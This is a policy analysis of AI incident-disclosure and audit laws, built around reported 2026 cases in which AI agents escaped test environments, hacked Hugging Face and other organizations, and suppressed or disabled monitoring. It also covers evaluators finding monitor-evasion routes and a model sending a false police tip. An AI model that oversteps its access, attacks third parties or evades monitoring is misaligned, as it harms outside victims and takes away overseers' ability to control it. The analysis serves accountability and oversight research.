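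KQED also says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion may be narrower, because it covers only deception that a test was designed to provoke. ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking inside the test environment, but OpenAI did not ask the models to leave that environment or subvert its controls. Some of the earlier rule-breaking also occurred during training rather than in a hacking test.

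Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI called the hack a "warning shot" for the world, which helps the state's case. But the models were trying to get test answers, and nothing suggests they were close to causing mass casualties. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that no report was due. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, also says the incident fell outside the disclosure rules.

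A later discovery fits the fourth kind better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this deceptively and outside a test, OpenAI may have been required to report it to California. The public cannot tell whether it did, because incident reports under SB 53 are confidential.

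The narrow definition may have mattered most in late May. Suppose SB 53 had required developers to report any model that reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI's team had noticed the first such access on May 26, the date OpenAI gives for it. A report would have been due by June 10, a month before the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing, and senior staff might then have recognized the danger when they dealt with the outage in July. Citations serve the same purpose under the mine-safety law.

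The broader duty could produce too many reports. Developers run enormous numbers of tests, and if they had to report every stray connection, officials might miss the serious ones.

### The same facts under New York's law and the SEC's rule

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply in July. It will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days from discovery in California. But the final text, as amended in March 2026, largely follows California's definition of a critical safety incident, so developers would probably not have to report a similar hack in New York in 2027, for the same reasons.

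The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader definition of a reportable incident. It included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of very serious harm. It didn't require injury or proof of deception. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face hack fell outside this definition, though it could still have disputed the evidence of increased risk. New York dropped the provision, which best fitted the first major incident, when it aligned its law with California's.

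Since December 2023, the SEC has required listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. Companies must decide without unreasonable delay. The US Attorney General can postpone the disclosure to protect national security or public safety. The rule did not apply to OpenAI or Hugging Face because neither had listed shares.

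Even if OpenAI had been publicly listed, it might not have had to disclose the hack. The SEC's rule covers unauthorized events on or through a company's own systems that endanger those systems or the information in them. The agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, so there was an incident to assess. But OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked, and its lawyers could have argued that it would not matter to investors.

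Harm to the other company counts only indirectly. If a listed developer's agent broke into a hospital chain's systems but left the developer's own unharmed, the hospital chain would have an incident to report if it was also listed. The developer would have to disclose the break-in under this rule only if it also had a material incident of its own. The rule dates from before AI agents attacked companies by themselves, when a company that learned of a cyberattack was nearly always the victim.

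The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, has a gap much like California's. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Two members introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement and named the hack as an example of the danger, but the draft was dated July 13, before either company had announced anything.

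| Law or proposal | Deadline | Would it have covered the hack? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Probably not |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | 72 hours | Probably |
| RAISE Act, final text | 72 hours | Probably not, and not yet in force |
| SEC rule | Four business days after finding the incident material | No, because OpenAI was not listed |

OpenAI identified its models on July 20 and disclosed this publicly the next day, sooner than any of these laws would have required. Shorter deadlines would not have produced more information about this hack, though a broader definition of an incident might have brought out some of the earlier warning signs.

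### How other incidents became public

The law did not require OpenAI to make its announcement, but the company had limited room to stay silent. Hugging Face had already published its account and was reconstructing what the agents had done. Fifteen state attorneys general later wrote that Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to the FBI. OpenAI would have looked much worse if investigators had traced the attack to the company before it spoke up.

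The day before, OpenAI had disclosed a different incident, under less pressure to do so. KQED reports that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and that OpenAI had paused the model.

Within days, other developers disclosed their own incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three outside organizations. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* also notes this finding. Meta disclosed a breakout, and Google disclosed events from May only after a newspaper asked about them.

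Public attention to one company evidently led others to search their records or publish what they had found. Competitors also seem to have paid attention to each other's disclosures, as US factories did when they reported greenhouse gas emissions. After OpenAI admitted to a serious incident, a rival risked less embarrassment by announcing a smaller one, and more if it kept quiet and a journalist found out.

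KQED warned in July that silence from developers such as Google DeepMind and Meta did not mean they had had no similar incidents. Google and Meta later disclosed some. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the developers that have disclosed nothing had no incidents, failed to look, or looked and withheld the results.

Later disclosures were often slow. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies often took weeks or months to reveal breakouts, sometimes doing so only after independent researchers had discovered them. OpenAI's models allegedly accessed private data on Australian government websites in June, but the press reports cited in Platkin LLP's complaint against five AI companies date from September 23. The complaint also cites reports that Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall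 to reach vote counts in Georgia.

On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". When California sued two months later, the company had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but had told the state about more than 80, according to the complaint. About two-thirds had therefore not been made public. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have needed time to investigate others or warn the organizations affected. Nobody outside the company can judge this without knowing what the incidents were.

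### Incidents that nobody can count

Counts of AI incidents cannot be compared without a shared definition of an incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK explains that the 80 are losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly reached a website without permission might count the same as several hundred agents breaking into a company. According to Platkin LLP's complaint, the reported number of events under investigation across the industry rose from dozens to hundreds to thousands.

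The two companies' figures also can't be compared as rates. Anthropic's review covered 141,000 test runs, but three hacked organizations don't necessarily mean three bad runs, because many runs could have been involved in one break-in. OpenAI hasn't published the number of runs behind its figure of 80, so nobody outside the company can work out a rate.

Undiscovered incidents are even harder to count, but officials could estimate their number by comparing two independent searches. Suppose a developer lists 80 incidents, and outside researchers, working without the list, find 20. If 16 of those 20 are also on the list, the developer has probably found about 80% of all incidents (16 ÷ 20), so the total is probably about 100 (80 ÷ 0.8).

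The method assumes that an incident's chance of appearing on one list does not depend on whether it appears on the other. This is probably not exactly true, because noisy attacks are easier for everyone to notice than quiet ones. The lists would then overlap more than the method assumes, and the estimate of 100 would be too low, though still more informative than the developer's count alone.

To do this, officials would need the full list of incidents, with dates and targets. California says OpenAI would not provide that list. The state has a total that it cannot check, and SB 53 does not require the company to supply the list.

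### The attorneys general and the request to amend SB 53

Officials made their first organized response on August 3, when the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, sent a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They wrote that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked it to preserve 11 categories of documents, covering the hack, earlier warning signs and any staff complaints about safeguards, and demanded that it protect whistleblowers.

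The letter relied on press articles and on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published. It could still lead to new information later, because a company that destroys documents after such a request risks penalties in court.

The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show it could do so safely. Stopping would have prevented a repeat of the Hugging Face attack during such a test, but not an escape during ordinary training. It would also have left OpenAI knowing less about the dangers it is supposed to disclose, because OpenAI uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

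The same day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The two requests would have different effects, although they sound similar.

OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, Engadget reported. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections during development. A duty to monitor is a conduct rule and does not by itself require a company to report what it finds. Unless California also changed its definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could discover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face and not have to report it to the state.

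OpenAI's wording is also narrow. It would cover the Hugging Face hack, but perhaps not the incident in which a model posted to GitHub, since that model may not have bypassed anyone's security. It focuses on third parties, so it might not cover agents that take over only the developer's own systems, although such a takeover can be a step toward attacking someone else.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had followed OpenAI's lobbying on the bill, welcomed the request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. The Next Web also quotes Business Insider's Pranav Dixit, who took the more cynical view that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were while taking credit for slowing them down. Both views can be true. OpenAI had already begun paying for better monitoring, so a law requiring its competitors to do the same would cost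 it relatively little.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act on it. Reports on the state's lawsuit in November mention no amendment, which suggests none passed. SB 53 requires the state to revisit the law every year, so lawmakers may consider the idea again.

### What California's lawsuit adds

Bonta's November 16 lawsuit against OpenAI relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, not SB 53. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of poor safety procedures, testing a dangerous product without oversight, and misleading the public.

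To support its claim about misleading statements, the state compares OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing with what the company later admitted. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI conceded after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If the assurances were specific enough, the state can argue that they were false when OpenAI made them.

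The public-nuisance claim does not depend on any statement by OpenAI. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing interfered with other people's use of their property, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing in this way. OpenAI could respond that tests of dangerous abilities are valuable because they reveal what safeguards a model needs. California could accept this, because its complaint is about inadequate containment and monitoring. If the state wins, a judge could dictate how OpenAI tests its models, which would be a conduct rule made by a court.

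Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. NPR reports that the suit draws on the company's disclosures, and the Associated Press mentions the October report that agents had been able to disable monitoring and a research report a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise. OpenAI's August account includes passages in which an agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky. These passages are useful to safety researchers and to anyone suing the company.

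Lawyers at other developers will have noticed that a company gives its opponents evidence when it publishes a frank report on an incident. A developer that fully describes its training data under California's AB 2013 does the same. Disclosures to investors can also become evidence. In its suit against Anthropic and four other developers, Platkin LLP quotes Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company warned investors about uninsurable catastrophes.

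But in the California case, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, discouraging employees from speaking up about safety and hiding the extent of the problem, so the case does not simply reward silence. A court could encourage disclosure by ordering smaller penalties for incidents that a company promptly reported, but SB 53 does not require this.

OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out has some basis, since Anthropic, Meta and Google had incidents as well. Its spokesperson also told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behavior since July. OpenAI published a detailed technical report in August, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published an independent investigation of the models' behavior the same day. None of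 this answers the allegation about what OpenAI told the public before July, and no court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

### Which channel worked

Public exposure mattered most at first. Hugging Face noticed the attack, stopped it and published an account, and journalists and outside researchers then uncovered more incidents. This depended on the victim being a technology company that was willing to talk and had a security team skilled enough to reconstruct thousands of actions. A small library or clinic might never notice that an agent had entered its systems, or might prefer not to tell anyone.

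Officials learned of the hack at about the same time as everyone else, or from the companies directly. KQED reports that OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Officials made their own distinctive contribution only in the autumn, when California's investigation led to the admission of more than 80 losses of control. The Attorney General conducted that investigation under a general power that existed before SB 53.

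SB 53's incident-reporting duty had no visible effect. OpenAI may have mentioned the hack in one of the confidential summaries of internal risk that the law requires, but Bonta still had to issue subpoenas. Investors also played little part, because OpenAI had no public shareholders who could sell their shares and the SEC's rule did not apply.

OpenAI did change its conduct. It locked away the main model involved, increased its monitoring, further isolated its test environments and delayed some large training runs. The Next Web reports that it also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

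Publicity may not be the only reason OpenAI made changes, because a company whose own systems have been overrun has good reason to fix them. Yet an OpenAI team had seen agents misbehaving in late May, and the company made its largest changes only after the attack became public. The attack was also far more serious than the earlier events, so there is no way to separate the effect of the publicity from that of the damage.

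California alleges that on September 20, even after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during training and accessed an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected it within minutes, much faster than in July, but the training run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened.

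## Who checks what AI companies disclose

OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its models more than 80 times, but the state had no way to check the figure. Most disclosures about AI have the same weakness, and the company that writes the report is also the one it may embarrass.

A listed US company must have an outside accounting firm audit its annual financial statements. The auditor tests the figures against bank records, contracts and inventory, then gives an opinion on whether the statements follow published rules. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but an SEC-supervised board inspects audit firms' work. Nobody has to give a similar opinion on the risk factors in the same annual report, or on the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. Readers can therefore put more trust in Anthropic's cash figure than in its account of how likely its models are to resist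 shutdown.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has let outsiders test some of its claims. In August 2026 it published its second risk report, an assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the 186-page report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) The company also admitted to a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses. A company can evidently report bad news about itself, but readers had to trust that Anthropic had found all of it.

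Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. Some are about the models' abilities, such as the claim that they are unlikely to be hiding strong skills. Others are about the models' aims, or about whether safeguards would stop a misaligned model before it did great harm.

In October, METR, the nonprofit evaluation group that also investigated the Hugging Face hack, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

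METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, more because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe than because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last doubt greatly reduces what a reader can learn from a reassuring report. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and Anthropic's methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the methods would produce a "low" rating only 5% of the time when the risk is high, that rating should cut the reader's estimate to about 1%. If they would do so 60% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 14%.

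The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have withheld them for security reasons rather than to look better, since an example of a model evading a monitor is useful to anyone who wants to do the same. But even honest redaction tends to remove bad news. If a monitor caught 9 of the 10 attempts described in a public report and 5 of the 10 described in the withheld part, the public would see a 90% detection rate when the rate across all 20 attempts was 70%.

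People who have only the public version of a safety report should therefore assume that the safeguards are somewhat worse than they look. They cannot tell how much worse, because that depends on what the company removed.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times, with varying access:

| METR review, 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
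| May, on automated research | The February report and some other private material | Agreed that the risk was very low | The report did not support its conclusion |
| October, on misalignment | The internal August report only | Agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low | The evidence could not rule out misalignment |
| November, on automated research | The private August report and extensive internal data | Agreed that the risk was low | The models may have passed an early warning threshold |

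In the May review, METR (2026) looked at Anthropic's argument that its models could not yet take over research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

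Auditors are supposed to find errors like the one in the survey, which no reader of a summary could have found. The error also shows that a company can reach the right conclusion from a poor argument. Readers who trust a company because its past conclusions were correct may be misled when circumstances change.

AI models are improving quickly, so a review of a company's risk disclosures may be out of date by the time it is published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the models Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR also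 estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the risk is considered low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, that reason will weaken as they improve.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR had far better access for its November report than for the October one. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview staff. Anthropic has since begun to "embed" evaluators, who work inside the company much as its own risk staff do.

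According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of what it knows would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who can publish their conclusions. The update also cites a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

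Not every evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic plans three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second level |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the first level and is reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights after seeing the review. A trial period makes some sense, since an evaluator who does not understand how the company works can make mistakes. But it also gives an evaluator who hopes to move up a level a reason to be agreeable.

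The companies did not readily offer publication rights. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control, weeks after both had publicly endorsed evaluators' independence. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports. Reuters also saw a contract of the kind some evaluators have signed, which can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The companies fear that evaluators will take their secrets to rivals, but the facts an evaluator needs to explain a risk can be the ones a company considers its most valuable secrets.

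OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research had stricter terms. It began on the day OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face hack, and METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks. The researchers found ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of actions. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal any redactions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

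If OpenAI's account is right, embedded review changed conduct here without the public learning the details. OpenAI's engineers could use the 61 pages to repair the system, but customers had only the summary, so they could not judge how serious the flaws had been.

### The audit laws in Illinois and California

A developer can end an outside evaluation that it agreed to voluntarily. Illinois has made a form of outside checking compulsory through SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

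The law otherwise resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope, so the audits will apply to roughly the same few large developers. These developers must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and report serious incidents. These duties begin in January 2027 and the audits a year later, according to Latham & Watkins. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

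Lawmakers elsewhere had tried and failed to require audits. California legislators dropped the audit requirement from SB 53, and New York removed a similar one from the RAISE Act after months of negotiation (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The technology industry lobbied hard against the Illinois bill too, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

Under Illinois's SB 315, the auditor measures a company against the company's own framework. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the bill as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended, which is true only in this limited sense. If a developer promises to test each model for help with biological weapons, the auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests and kept the results, but does not have to decide whether the tests were any good. An auditor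 could therefore be right to pass a company in the same month that METR was right to call its safety evidence inadequate.

OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and California has not publicly taken a side. Under SB 315, an auditor would have to examine whether the company complied, so someone outside the company would at least read the framework and the test results together. Because audits would be annual, this could happen many months after the model's release. The auditor would also have to interpret the same ambiguous sentence in the framework, and a company will probably prefer an auditor who reads it generously.

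California's new laws let AI developers decide whether to hire outside assessors. SB 813 sets out how third-party organizations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the law as the first framework of its kind in the country. Governor Newsom's executive order N-9-26 cannot require developers to hire assessors, because a governor's order generally directs state agencies and doesn't create new duties for private companies.

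A developer might still volunteer for assessment. If someone sued it over an injury, it could cite a good assessment as evidence that it took reasonable care. Customers such as banks might also insist on an assessment. If enough developers agree to be assessed, people may begin to wonder why the others do not.

The most careful companies have the most to gain from volunteering for assessment, while careless ones can stay away. A legal benefit would attract more companies, but it would also give them more reason to seek a lenient assessor. The registry's standards will have to be strict enough to keep such assessors out.

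### Independence without agreed standards

An auditor whom the client chooses and pays has a reason to please the client. If an AI developer pays an auditor $2 million a year and can replace it at any time, an unfavorable opinion could cost the auditor $10 million over five years, while a lenient one costs it nothing unless someone finds out. Accountants have the same incentive, but inspections and lawsuits make leniency more expensive for them.

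METR avoids part of this problem. According to Chan and Huamani, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models. It still depends on developers because it can't do its work without that access, and a harsh report might lead a company to choose a different evaluator next time. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they review. That rule is sensible, but a company that picks its own reviewers has influence over them even if it doesn't pay them.

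One remedy is for a state agency, rather than the developer, to choose the auditor from a list and pay it from a fee on all developers, so that the auditor has no client to please. None of the American laws above appears to do this. It would be difficult while so few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them already work with several of the companies.

The lack of standards is harder to fix. Auditors can check a company's reported revenue against established accounting rules. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, doubts that AI safety is ready for such audits. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that developers' claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training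 may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

Cotra would have evaluators spend their time producing evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Companies could then copy one another's methods, outside scientists who gain little from going fast could contribute, and readers could spot evaluators who are too friendly to the companies or not very good. She says researchers at AI companies already read each other's safety reports for practical help but find too little detail in them.

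Her argument makes the Illinois audits look premature, but they could still be useful. An auditor can check whether a company ran the test it promised before release, even if nobody agrees on what the test proves. Audits limited to questions like that would catch some broken promises, and the records companies kept for them would help later investigators. The danger is that readers will take "passed its audit" to mean "safe", just as some people have for decades taken a clean financial audit to mean a sound business.

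### What companies owe the EU's AI Office

The European Union relies less on hired auditors and more on officials. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. The law presumes that the most powerful of these models pose "systemic risk", so their developers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

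A code of practice fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can use it to show compliance with the act. Between them, the act and the code divide information as follows:

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation | On request | No |
| Safety framework and report on each model | In full | A summary, where it would help to reduce systemic risk |
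| Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | No duty to publish |

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the report on each model must describe how the developer has used that model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what details about internal use the developer must give.

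The code's incident rules are broader than those in California's SB 53. The code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks, within five days, one of its shorter deadlines. SB 53, by contrast, probably did not require a report on the Hugging Face hack.

The Commission can also check the disclosures it receives. Since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $81 billion in annual revenue, Anthropic's annualized rate in October, could be fined up to about $2.4 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

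The act also allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing it access to a model. Such fines could deter incomplete answers like those California says OpenAI gave to the state's subpoenas. A European official who suspects a report is wrong can ask to test the model, but will need people able to run the tests.

The Commission may soon use these powers. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organizations.

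Some lawyers think the act does not cover such testing, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the model reaches the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype, so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode is exempt.

The Commission has at least two replies. The first is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were outside the laboratory. OpenAI could answer that the phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and that it had meant to keep its agents inside. The Commission could also argue that developers must assess systemic risk over a model's whole life, so a company that later sells the model, or a closely related one, must account for what happened during development. This second argument seems stronger, but it fails if the company never releases the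 model.

Timing is another obstacle. The duties were already in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the Commission could not enforce them until three weeks later, on August 2. It would have a stronger case over later events, such as the September escape that California alleges.

If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the EU's reporting system would not cover the months when a developer is using its most capable model and nobody outside has seen it. Under SB 53, California receives summaries of the risk from internal use during that time, so it would get information earlier than the EU, even though the EU would have greater powers.

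### Public disclosure and confidential reporting

Companies usually tell officials or evaluators more than they tell the public, as OpenAI did with its losses of control. This raises the question of how much a society gains from information that only a few people can see.

Charnock and colleagues work through this for models that companies use internally for sensitive tasks such as AI research. They list what a developer should disclose about each model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and then ask what could go wrong if it did. They would start with these four items, which they think are useful and cause companies little trouble:

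- the worrying behavior the company watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees any;
- how far the internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones;
- the safeguards on the internal models;
- the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews, and how.

One recommendation is that a developer publish a general report and send sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators, at least every 90 days and sooner if its use of the models changes significantly.

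Security is the clearest reason to keep some details private. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch a misbehaving model or user. Publishing alignment practices usually reveals no particular weakness, but publishing exactly how a safeguard such as a monitor works might help a person or a model evade it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a different reason for the company's heavy redactions to METR's November report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that explaining what drove the speedup would be commercially damaging and would give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is a good one for withholding details of how to train a model faster, but it is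 much weaker for details of how to monitor one, because everybody is better off if competitors copy monitoring methods that work. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't judge which reason mattered more because they can't see the redacted passages.

Confidentiality can also make companies more candid. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to publish may discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, since it might have to reveal what it finds. It may decide not to run a safety test, for example, if it would have to publish a failure. It has less to fear from an evaluator who will help fix problems before they become public. With Anthropic's permission, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, which the company could then repair.

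Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify private reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because SB 53 leaves a written record that regulators can use against them later. This seems too optimistic, because a record deters a company only if someone is likely to compare it with the facts, and SB 53 assigns nobody to do that.

Confidential reporting does worst on accountability. If a regulator receives an alarming report and does nothing, voters never learn that there was anything to act on. Confidential reporting did little to cut US factories' greenhouse-gas emissions. AI regulators might do better, since a report of a dangerous model is more urgent than a yearly carbon dioxide figure, but there is little evidence yet that they will.

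Much of the dispute is about details that most people would never read. A company could keep private how its monitors work and still publish whether an evaluator agreed with its risk rating, how many incidents it had reported to officials, and whether its models had crossed a warning threshold. The most useful of these disclosures may be about redactions. In November, METR was free to say whether its findings depended significantly on material Anthropic had removed. The evaluators in OpenAI's pilot could not say on their own authority whether OpenAI had removed anything.

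## The free-speech challenge and the federal proposals

Outsiders can check a developer's safety framework only if the developer publishes one, and companies have begun to dispute whether a state may require such disclosures. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, argues in court that a California disclosure law violates its right to free speech. Some members of Congress have proposed replacing the state laws with a federal one. Other members and Anthropic's chief executive say disclosure is no longer enough.

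### How courts review compelled disclosures

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak as well as its power to silence one. A law that makes a developer publish a document therefore regulates its speech, and whether the law survives depends largely on which of three tests a judge applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe them:

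| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Hard to predict |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

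Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that the state could require him to add that those clients might still owe court costs. Judges have since used the lenient test from that case to uphold many ordinary disclosures, such as country-of-origin labels on meat.

Companies have had some success arguing that a required disclosure is not factual or uncontroversial. In the conflict-minerals case, a federal appeals court in Washington left in place companies' duty to report where their minerals came from, but barred the SEC from making them state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The judges thought the phrase made a company confess moral blame for a war. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy centers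 tell clients about low-cost abortions available through the state. The notice was accurate, but the Court said abortion was anything but an uncontroversial topic.

Two 2024 rulings matter more for AI because they came from the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other listed subjects. It suggested that a state could require a company to publish its existing policies, but not to take positions on politically fraught categories the state had chosen. The second ruling concerned a law that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children. The court applied strict scrutiny because the businesses had to "opine on" those risks and mitigate them.

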